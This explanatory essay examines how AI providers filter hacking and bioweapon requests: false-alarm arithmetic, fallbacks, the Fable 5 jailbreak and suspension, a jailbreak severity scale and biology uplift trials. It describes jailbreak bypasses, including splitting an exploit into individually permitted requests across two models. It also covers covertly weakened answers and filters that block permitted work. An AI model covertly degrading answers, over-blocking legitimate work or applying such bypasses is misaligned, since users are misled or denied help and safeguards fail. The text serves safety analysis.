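The classifier made some errors when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second review, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test attacks by Anthropic staff, who did not know it was running.

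### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. For example, if 10 of a provider's 10 million exchanges are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest would block about 5,000 harmless exchanges and 9 or 10 harmful ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9.5 | about 5,000 |
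| Let through | 0.5 | about 9,995,000 |

The provider blocks about 5,010 exchanges, and nine or ten of them are harmful. The chance that a given alarm is true is 9.5/5,010, or roughly 0.2%. In general, if h is the share of harmful exchanges, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the chance is:

hr / (hr + (1 − h)f)

Better recall hardly changes the result. If the classifier caught all 10, still only 0.2% of its alarms would be true. For half of them to be true, the provider would have to cut the false positive rate about 500-fold, to roughly one in a million.

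A 0.2% chance that a flagged user is dangerous can be enough reason to block an answer. An honest user loses one answer and can rephrase the question, and the provider may have prevented something terrible. But it is a very poor reason to close an account, because a provider that banned people automatically on the first alarm would expel up to 5,000 honest users for every nine or ten dangerous ones.

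A user who has 100 exchanges a month has 1,200 a year. If each exchange carries an independent 0.05% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.9995^1200, or about 45%. If a single false alarm closed an account, nearly half of these users would lose theirs within a year.

If errors were random, waiting for a third or fourth alarm would spare most of these people, since chance errors seldom repeat. But the microbiologist sets off the filter repeatedly for the same reason, so a rule based on repetition would single her out. A determined attacker may return under another name, and AI Lab Watch doubts that bans work at all because people can open more accounts.

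Providers can check alarms before acting on them. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each of the 5,010 alarms, the work would take about 420 hours, or more than ten people for a full week. If a second automated check dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the true ones, about 50 false and eight or nine true alarms would remain. About one in seven would then be real, and there would be few enough for people to read carefully. OpenAI follows this order with Astra, where accounts that reach a risk threshold may go to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a person. The company can also tighten an account's filter instead of closing the account.

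The assumed 95% is also probably too high, because it reflects performance on prepared examples, while a real attacker can keep changing the request until something gets through. Any harmful exchange the classifier misses, shown as an average of one half in the bottom row, could come from the most capable person.

### What the user sees when a classifier fires

When a classifier flags a request or an answer, the simplest response is to refuse. Refusing is safe and easy to understand, but it lets attackers learn which attempts failed, and honest users who are flagged get no answer.

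Falling back to a weaker model is gentler than refusing a request. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests that set off the hacking or biology filters to a less powerful model and notified the user. A fallback suits a filter with many false alarms, because most people still get a usable answer. It protects against misuse only to the extent that the weaker model lacks the dangerous skill. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had just joined Anthropic, praised Fable 5 but found its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

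A system can also pause an answer partway through. If OpenAI's activation classifiers detect a suspicious pattern, the answer stops appearing while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, and then it either continues or ends. For an honest user this means a delay, which matters more when the model is carrying out a long task. Before the release, Notebookcheck reported that Astra's safeguards would flag some ordinary work, so tasks might slow down, pause or stop.

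Finally, the provider can make the answer worse without telling the user. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, though for requests about building advanced AI and not for weapons. According to the model's system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), the system would reduce Claude's effectiveness on requests such as designing the infrastructure to train large models. It could do this by altering the prompt or steering the model's internal activity, for example, with no fallback and no notice. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

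Anthropic's reason was that recent models can speed up the development of their successors. Using Claude to build a competing model already broke Anthropic's terms, and the company wanted to avoid helping the people most willing to break them. A more general argument for secrecy is that an attacker who sees a block knows to try again, as the people in Anthropic's public demonstration could, while one who gets a weak answer may think it is the best the model can do.

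The objections came within hours of the release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that they came from critics of closed models and from safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best tools "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the case that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic kept the use of the model for itself while sabotaging it for others.

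False positives strengthen the case against hidden measures. A rate of 0.03% would mean 3,000 weakened answers in 10 million exchanges, and some would go to people doing permitted work. After a refusal, they could appeal, rephrase or use another model, but they may rely on an answer they don't know was weakened. The provider also loses the complaints that would have revealed its mistake. In biology or medicine, a plausible but weakened answer could itself be dangerous.

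Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the release and made the safeguards visible. A spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and added that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

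## Where the line is drawn for hacking requests

Much of computer security concerns vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in software that let someone make it do things its owner never intended. A programmer who learns of a vulnerability writes a patch to correct it, while an attacker writes an exploit, which is code that uses the vulnerability to break in. Both need the same information before they start writing, so they may send a chatbot the same request.

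Blocking all such answers would probably hurt defenders more than attackers. Security researchers have long held that finding flaws and reporting them responsibly does more good than harm, and Anthropic points out that the US government takes the same view. But the benefit depends on someone fixing the flaw. Attackers can work out the flaw from a public report or a patch and build an exploit to use against anyone who hasn't updated. Anthropic therefore tries to stop its models from generating exploits automatically, while allowing a good deal of flaw-finding.

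Exploits have legitimate uses too. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems, and a tester may write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix. The tester does much the same work as a criminal hacker but has the owner's permission, which the model cannot check.

### Four classes of request

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic published the list that its classifiers for Fable 5 are meant to follow. It sorts requests about computer security into four classes:

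| Class | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water plant; hiding from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be honest |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that are open to the public; finding flaws that other tools already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
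| Benign use | Fixing known flaws; investigating a break-in; taking malware apart to see what it does | Allow |

A request belongs in the prohibited class if it would help attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly practise evading security software and moving data out of a network, but it blocks these requests because the potential harm is high and real attacks often use the same techniques.

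Some tasks in different classes look very similar. Debugging malware is prohibited, while reverse-engineering it (working out from the finished program what it does) is benign. Both conversations contain the same malicious code, and both users ask how it works. It may take several messages to distinguish someone improving ransomware from an analyst trying to stop it, when the first user asks for help fixing the code.

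Flaw-finding is even harder to classify because its risk depends on what other AI models can do. Anthropic considers it beneficial for Fable 5 to find and fix a vulnerability that many widely available models can also find, but treats the request as high-risk if only Fable 5 can find it. A request can therefore move from high-risk to beneficial when another company releases a better model. Open-weight models count towards this comparison, and once people have downloaded one that can find a given kind of flaw, a filter on a hosted model does little to keep that ability from attackers.

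The classifiers for computer security do not cover ordinary fraud, cheating in games, automated ticket-buying or theft from cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic uses other classifiers for some of these subjects and does not consider others harmful.

### The safety margin

The large fraction of low-risk requests that Fable 5 blocks falls within its safety margin. Requests range from secure coding to ransomware, and the classifier's threshold is set so that blocking begins before requests become dangerous. Most requests within the margin are safe, but a threshold set exactly where the danger begins would leave no room for mistakes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made the margin much wider for this model than for any earlier one.

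Suppose the classifier gives each of ten requests a 10% chance of being harmful, and its ratings are accurate on average, so about one of the ten is harmful. With a threshold of 50%, the classifier lets all ten through. Lowering the threshold to 5% makes it block all ten, so about nine people with harmless requests get no answer.

Because the filter has a margin, a user can get past it and obtain something that the classifier should have blocked but that was very unlikely to do harm. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak, which gives access to one dangerous skill, and a universal jailbreak are more serious. A report that someone bypassed a filter with a wide margin is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what they obtained.

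### OpenAI's rerouting

OpenAI also sends suspicious requests to a weaker model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, as it stood in May 2026, describes how this worked for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that OpenAI rated High for hacking ability. The company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords. Classifiers checked the remaining requests for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to the older GPT-5.2.

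Anthropic's fallback for Fable 5 applies to the request that triggered it. OpenAI began by checking whole accounts, so a programmer whose work looked suspicious could lose the stronger model for other tasks too, and had to join the company's trusted-access scheme to get it back. Account-level checks penalize false alarms more heavily, but they are also harder to evade, because an attacker can't regain the stronger model just by rewording the request. OpenAI said it planned to move to checking individual requests in most cases.

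OpenAI acknowledged that the system might flag legitimate security work and even work unrelated to security. It expected to reroute a very small share of traffic and gave users a way to report mistakes. Users could see in the API logs which model had answered, but at first only Codex's command-line tool showed a notice on screen.

Since then OpenAI's models have become much better at hacking. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits. As the strongest models improve, a fallback withholds more from attackers, and also from honest users when it is triggered by mistake.

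### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. According to The Hacker News (2026), one outside partner found before the release that Fable 5 complied with none of its single harmful requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. In Anthropic's own pre-release test, the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on attack tasks, though Anthropic did not try to evade them in that test.

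Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards. According to Anthropic, they got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report.

On June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive, an order under the rules that restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that the government believed it had learned of a jailbreak, but Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of one.

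Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI, and advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need ways to identify their users.

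Anthropic complied but objected the same evening. It had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could discover without any bypass. It argued that no provider can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases if the same standard applied to every company. It said it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

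Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a new classifier aimed at the reported technique. On June 26, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

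Nobody disputes that the filter failed to stop something it was supposed to stop, but there is disagreement about how much the failure mattered. Anthropic's best evidence that it mattered little is a comparison with other models. Anthropic found that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also found that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight series. If that is right, Fable 5 gave an attacker nothing in these cases that other models didn't already offer.

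However, the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained, and the government may have worried about what the same technique would produce against harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. Neither Amazon nor the government appears to have published its own account, so outsiders can't check that claim. Anthropic's first statement also mentioned only the finding of flaws, while its June 30 account mentioned exploit code. Fable 5 is meant to block exploit writing, even when the exploit is easy.

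Based on the public evidence, the bypass was real, but its results were too minor to justify a worldwide withdrawal. The government may have known more than it made public. But Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

When the new classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities. The change closed the bypass that had alarmed the government, but it seems unlikely to have kept much from an attacker, and it also blocked harmless requests from programmers.

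### Rating a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that AI companies and governments had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft from Anthropic proposes a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, and the rating depends on four scores, or axes:

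| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | Anyone can find it online |

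Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using AI models. A jailbreak might give experts valuable help but take a lot of patience to use, or it might work immediately but produce only beginner-level material. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the few good answers.

The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, and can then raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another one. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the jailbreak 0 without scoring the other axes.

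Anthropic illustrates the shortcut with Log4Shell, a notorious 2021 vulnerability in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to keep records of what they do. Suppose a jailbroken model had found this flaw in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it then, so the jailbreak would have given an attacker something new. The assessor would therefore give it a score for capability gain and go on to the other axes. The jailbreak may have little breadth if it finds only this one flaw, but the assessor can still raise the level, because a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software is one of the listed reasons for doing so.

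If the same jailbreak produced the same answer today, the capability gain would be zero, and so would the rating, because Log4Shell is public and every scanner detects it. The model's answer is the same in both years, but the rating differs because the tools available to everyone else have changed.

By this measure, the technique that led to Fable 5's suspension would probably rate 0 too, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. That result suits Anthropic, which drafted the scale, although Amazon, whose researchers reported the problem, is one of its partners in the project. The principle is still sound, because blocking an answer achieves little if the attacker can get it from another website.

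But a flaw can still do harm when the jailbreak is rated 0, because the rating measures only what the jailbreak adds. A company still running an unpatched copy of Log4j is as easy to break into as it was in 2021. The baseline also rises partly because of what AI developers release. If each developer treats whatever its competitors' models can do as safe, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

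### Complaints from defenders

Many security professionals objected to Fable 5 simply because it kept interrupting their work. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that during his first tests the system rerouted routine tasks to Opus 4.8. These tasks involved incident response, attack detection and basic forensics, which means examining computers for traces of a break-in. Anthropic's own list classes incident response as benign, so Lee was running into the filter's errors or its safety margin rather than a policy disagreement with Anthropic.

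*Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French programming site Developpez.com, reports similar frustration among researchers, who found that simple code analysis triggered filters they believed were based on keywords. Anthropic's classifiers don't use a list of words, but to users, a filter with a very wide margin may look much the same as one that reacts to the word "exploit".

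Anthropic had said that the fallback would occur in fewer than 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News notes, this figure includes justified fallbacks, so the share of sessions with a false alarm must be lower. But it is another average over all users, and the security firm CovertSwarm's *Claude Fable 5* says that for people who do security work, "that 5% is the job". If security work made up 2% of sessions, the filter could interrupt all of them and the total could still stay below 5%.

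Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). A provider that drives defenders away loses income, and if they switch to running models locally, it also can no longer see what they do.

On the other side, Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reports that security experts warned the guardrails might not be enough.

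### How Anthropic narrowed the filter

Anthropic's first concession was to let Claude Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, and it extended this to Fable 5.1 on September 1. Source code is the text that programmers write. A computer usually runs a compiled binary, a translation of that text into machine instructions that are very hard for people to read. Companies have the source code of their own software, while an outsider who wants to attack it often has only the binary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 therefore treats looking for flaws in source code as mostly defensive, and the company still blocks it in binaries.

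This is a sensible rule of thumb, because a classifier can detect which kind of code the user has supplied without having to infer the user's intent. It will sometimes let attackers through, since anyone can read the source code of free software such as Log4j. It will also sometimes block legitimate users, such as a hospital that wants to check a device it has bought but has only the binary.

Tests of the models give another reason for the change. In one test, Anthropic had its models look for flaws in 228 open-source projects and try to develop them into exploits. Mythos 5.1 and the weaker Opus 5 were about equally good at finding flaws, with Mythos 5.1 finding something in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 reached the top grade for exploitation on 17 targets, and Opus 5 on four. In another test, the models started from known crashes in the Firefox browser, with some of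 its usual defences removed. Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, against 131 for Opus 5. A filter that lets users find flaws but blocks them from developing exploits therefore withholds the skill at which the stronger model was clearly better.

That may not last. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the November model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Anthropic defines finding flaws that no other model can find as high-risk.

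Fable 5.1 also interrupted people less. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports 60% fewer false positives in computer security, while Axios reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different measures, because an intervention may be justified. Some of the drop may come from the new rule on source code, which allows requests that the filter used to block but doesn't make the filter better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Fable 5.1 still triggered the filter more readily than Opus 5, because Anthropic gave the more capable model a wider safety margin.

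Outside testers checked whether the looser filter was easier to beat. According to the system card, 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to pursue 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful answers to two, both dual-use. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities and never got a complete one from Fable 5.1 alone.

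In four sessions, however, Trajectory Labs produced a working exploit after adding a second, less capable model. Anthropic's review found that each request to Fable 5.1 was of a kind its policy allows, and that the second model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as much on their own. Still, the sessions show that an attacker can split a job into requests that are each permitted.

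Pogorelec reports that security-related blocks fell by about another 60% in early testing of Fable 5.2, released on November 9. If both reductions applied to the same user, 100 blocks under the original Fable 5 would have become 40 under Fable 5.1 and 16 under Fable 5.2. This estimate is rough because Anthropic measured the two drops differently, and the second again includes justified blocks. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

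Fable 5.2 still blocks requests for penetration testing and exploit writing, which go to Opus 4.8 instead. Providers increasingly serve the people who do this work through separate products. In November OpenAI introduced a model for finding exploitable vulnerabilities and developing fixes. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Anthropic offers Mythos to organisations that pass its verification programme.

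Anthropic also offers business customers outside that programme a product called Claude Security, which uses Mythos to scan their code and suggest repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only a patch or an alert, because without direct access to the model they have less chance to steer it towards an attack. A patch can still show an attacker where the hole was, but the attacker has to write the exploit without help from Mythos.

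## Where the line is drawn for biological and chemical weapons

A classifier for hacking requests can at least distinguish source code from a compiled binary. Biology offers few signs that clear, because legitimate work can also involve toxins and pathogens. The blood pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom, and making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against.

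Providers also filter biology more broadly than most subjects because the worst outcome is so bad. Nobody can recall a contagious disease once it spreads, whereas a company can often rebuild its computers after a cyberattack. That can justify blocking many harmless requests, but how many depends on how much the model would have helped a dangerous user.

### Four questions about anthrax

Anthrax is a bacterial disease of livestock that sometimes infects people, and several governments have tried to turn it into a weapon. Suppose four people ask a chatbot about it. A student wants the history of the 2001 attacks, when someone mailed anthrax spores to American newsrooms and senators. A doctor asks how to treat an infected patient. A researcher wants help with experiments to develop a better vaccine, and the fourth person wants a plan for a weapon.

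| Request | Narrow filter | Broad filter | Trusted-access account |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of the attacks | Allow | Block | Allow |
| Treating a patient | Allow | Block | Allow |
| Vaccine research | Allow | Block | Allow |
| Plan for a weapon | Block | Block | Block |

The narrow filter handles all four people correctly, but only because the fourth asked openly. Someone who poses as a vaccine researcher, and asks only what a vaccine researcher would ask, gets through. The broad filter blocks the impostor, but it also blocks the real researcher, the student and the doctor. If it uses a fallback, these three still get an answer from a weaker model, and that answer is probably good enough for the student.

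Trusted-access programs, such as Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, check who the user is instead of how a request is worded, so an impostor needs credentials as well as a cover story. This doesn't help if the attacker has legitimate credentials. The FBI concluded that the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters was a government scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, though he died before any trial.

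### Fable 5's biology filter

Anthropic already ran classifiers on its recent leading models to block help with chemical and biological weapons. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it added a classifier that covered biology and chemistry much more broadly, and almost every biology question went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Other companies' software that used Fable 5 through the programming interface got no answer to blocked questions by default, because developers had to set up the fallback themselves.

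Anthropic gave its reasons in August. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give an attacker abilities not available elsewhere. It also cited the US intelligence agencies' 2026 assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The third reason was that a more precise classifier would have taken weeks or months to build and delayed the model for everyone, including the many customers who never ask about biology.

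Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting access to the unfiltered model, for example by stealing its weights. The filter therefore matters less against such states than against people who can't get around it this way.

The filter frustrated users. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* reports that it interrupted some sessions mid-task over harmless requests, and quotes one observer who joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

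On August 7 Anthropic announced a narrower version of the classifier. Staff had spent several weeks rewriting its constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company, and had then retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks dropped by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now mostly reach Fable 5, and doctors and nurses get more help with clinical tasks.

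Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by August was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. In the anthrax example, the student and the doctor would now probably get their answers from Fable 5, but the vaccine researcher would not.

Anthropic hasn't published how many harmful requests the classifier missed before or after the change. It says only that it checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The 85% cut in fallbacks doesn't show how many harmful requests get through, since switching the classifier off would have cut fallbacks by 100%. Much of the improvement is probably real, because a filter that stops questions about blood tests can be loosened a lot without letting anything dangerous through.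 But outsiders can't check whether the new version also lets more harmful requests through.

Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises its members to publish the main results of biological safety tests but keep a model's specific weaknesses private (*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025)). An overall miss rate seems to belong with the main results, and Anthropic has published one for its nuclear classifier.

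Anthropic treats Opus 5, the weaker model, as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons. The fallback to Opus 5 therefore mainly withholds whatever Fable 5 can do beyond that, and the older, narrower classifiers still have to block requests for help with known weapons.

### How uplift decides what a filter is worth

A rough formula shows why uplift matters so much here:

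harm prevented per year = p × (k − 1) × s × H

Here p is the yearly chance of an attack without AI, k is the factor by which the model raises that chance, s is the share of the added risk the filter removes, and H is the harm from an attack. Suppose p is one in 10,000, H is a million deaths, the model doubles the chance and the filter removes half of the increase. The filter then saves 50 lives a year on average. If the model raises the chance by only a tenth, the filter saves five. If the model doesn't raise the chance at all, the filter saves nobody, so nothing offsets the harm of turning away researchers.

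Nobody knows p or H with any confidence, and s shrinks whenever an attacker can get the same help from an open-weight model. Researchers can gather evidence on k by measuring how much models help people with related but harmless work, but using those results to estimate the effect on actual attacks is guesswork. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future laboratory study found a fivefold uplift.

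### The argument that models already help

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey argue that the models of 2024 had already raised the risk. They questioned Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and report that all three gave accurate guidance on producing live poliovirus.

Brent and McKelvey dispute safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up by practice and find hard to write down. If laboratory work depends on it, a chatbot's instructions won't help a beginner much. As a counterexample, they cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb. They think much of what makes such a project succeed can be put into words, and that a model can supply it.

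The conversations are decent evidence that the models knew the steps. But they don't measure uplift, because no beginner tried to follow the instructions and nobody compared them with what a search engine would have found. We can also infer little from one successful bomb-maker about how many others tried and failed. If Brent and McKelvey are right, that is a problem for filters, because Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model that people can run without them.

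Sceptics reply that the information has been in scientific journals for years and that the hard part is the hands-on work. On that view k is close to one. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that quite a few scientists think existing precautions are enough.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could outscore 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. A METR researcher helped run a trial that summer to test whether such scores carried over to laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

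The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and chatbots, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The chatbots ran on the best models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory to learn skills used in building a virus from its genetic sequence, and they practised on a harmless virus. The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a chatbot.

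| Outcome | Chatbots and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row shows the trial's main measure, on which the two groups differed by one person (four against five). Chatbots seem to have helped with growing cells, although the difference is statistically significant only among participants who attended at least 35 sessions. Chatbot users also got further through nearly every stage of the work, even when they didn't finish.

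Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model. Their best estimate is that a chatbot made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The chatbot may therefore have had no effect or even made success less likely, but a fivefold uplift from these models looks very unlikely.

The trial was too small given how few participants succeeded. The organisers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group to complete the core tasks. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Outside experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) also overestimated success, expecting 12% and 27%.

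Over the eight weeks, the chatbot users came to see the models as less helpful, while the people without chatbots grew surer that one would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. That fits the sceptics' view, since a video can show how a skilled person works.

### Bad hands or bad advice

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, complicates this. It re-examines the chatbot group's conversations and notebooks for the task of assembling DNA. Before touching any equipment, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join. They could solve this problem entirely on a computer, so a chatbot should have been good at it.

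The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials as having chosen correctly, but many had ordered extra pieces along with the right ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more picked a wrong method. Of the 29 people whose plan could have worked, 12 succeeded at the bench, a rate of 41% rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

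Poor manual skill was thus a smaller obstacle than it had seemed, and wrong advice was a larger one. The 41% figure is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Still, the distinction matters for a filter because better models can stop giving bad advice, even though they won't improve anyone's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, and they expect that a repeat of the trial could find more uplift.

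A week earlier, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) had challenged the hands-on argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They object that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They accept that such judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

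The trial gives them some support. More than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells, far more than the organisers had expected. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, even with a laboratory, free materials and a simplified version of the work. However, 39 four-hour sessions come to 156 hours, or about four working weeks, and a determined person could keep at it for a year.

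### Is the information really public?

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet on biology problems solved at a computer. The researchers, most of them from SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, gave participants up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The gap suggests that public information isn't all that people need, even when they have plenty of time to search it. Beginners with models also beat experts without them on three of the four sets of questions where a comparison was possible.

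The comparison with experts is a little unfair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The study was also small. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 with some programming experience did the longer tasks. But the gap between the two groups of beginners is large, which counts against the claim that a chatbot merely repeats what anyone could look up. The models did much of the work of finding the right facts and applying them to a particular problem. They often scored higher alone than when beginners used them.

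These models were about as old as those in the laboratory trial, so newer technology can't explain the difference between 4.16 and 1.42. Zhang and colleagues measured correct answers, while Hong and colleagues measured successful experiments, which can fail in many ways even when the answers are correct.

Zhang and colleagues also asked participants about the safeguards, which were active during the study, and 89.6% reported little difficulty getting dual-use information. Developers were probably willing to release some of that information, so the figure isn't a failure rate. It does suggest that the filters of mid-2025 were narrow enough for a beginner to work on dual-use topics for hours without much trouble.

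### What developers find in newer models

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of this size with 2026 models, so the newest evidence comes mostly from developers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts all three models in that family, including the small, fast one, at the company's High level for biological and chemical risk. When SecureBio tested the largest, Sol, before its July release, the model outscored every human expert on each knowledge test. Such results have become less informative, because o3 similarly outscored most experts in 2025 but didn't give beginners the skills of a virologist.

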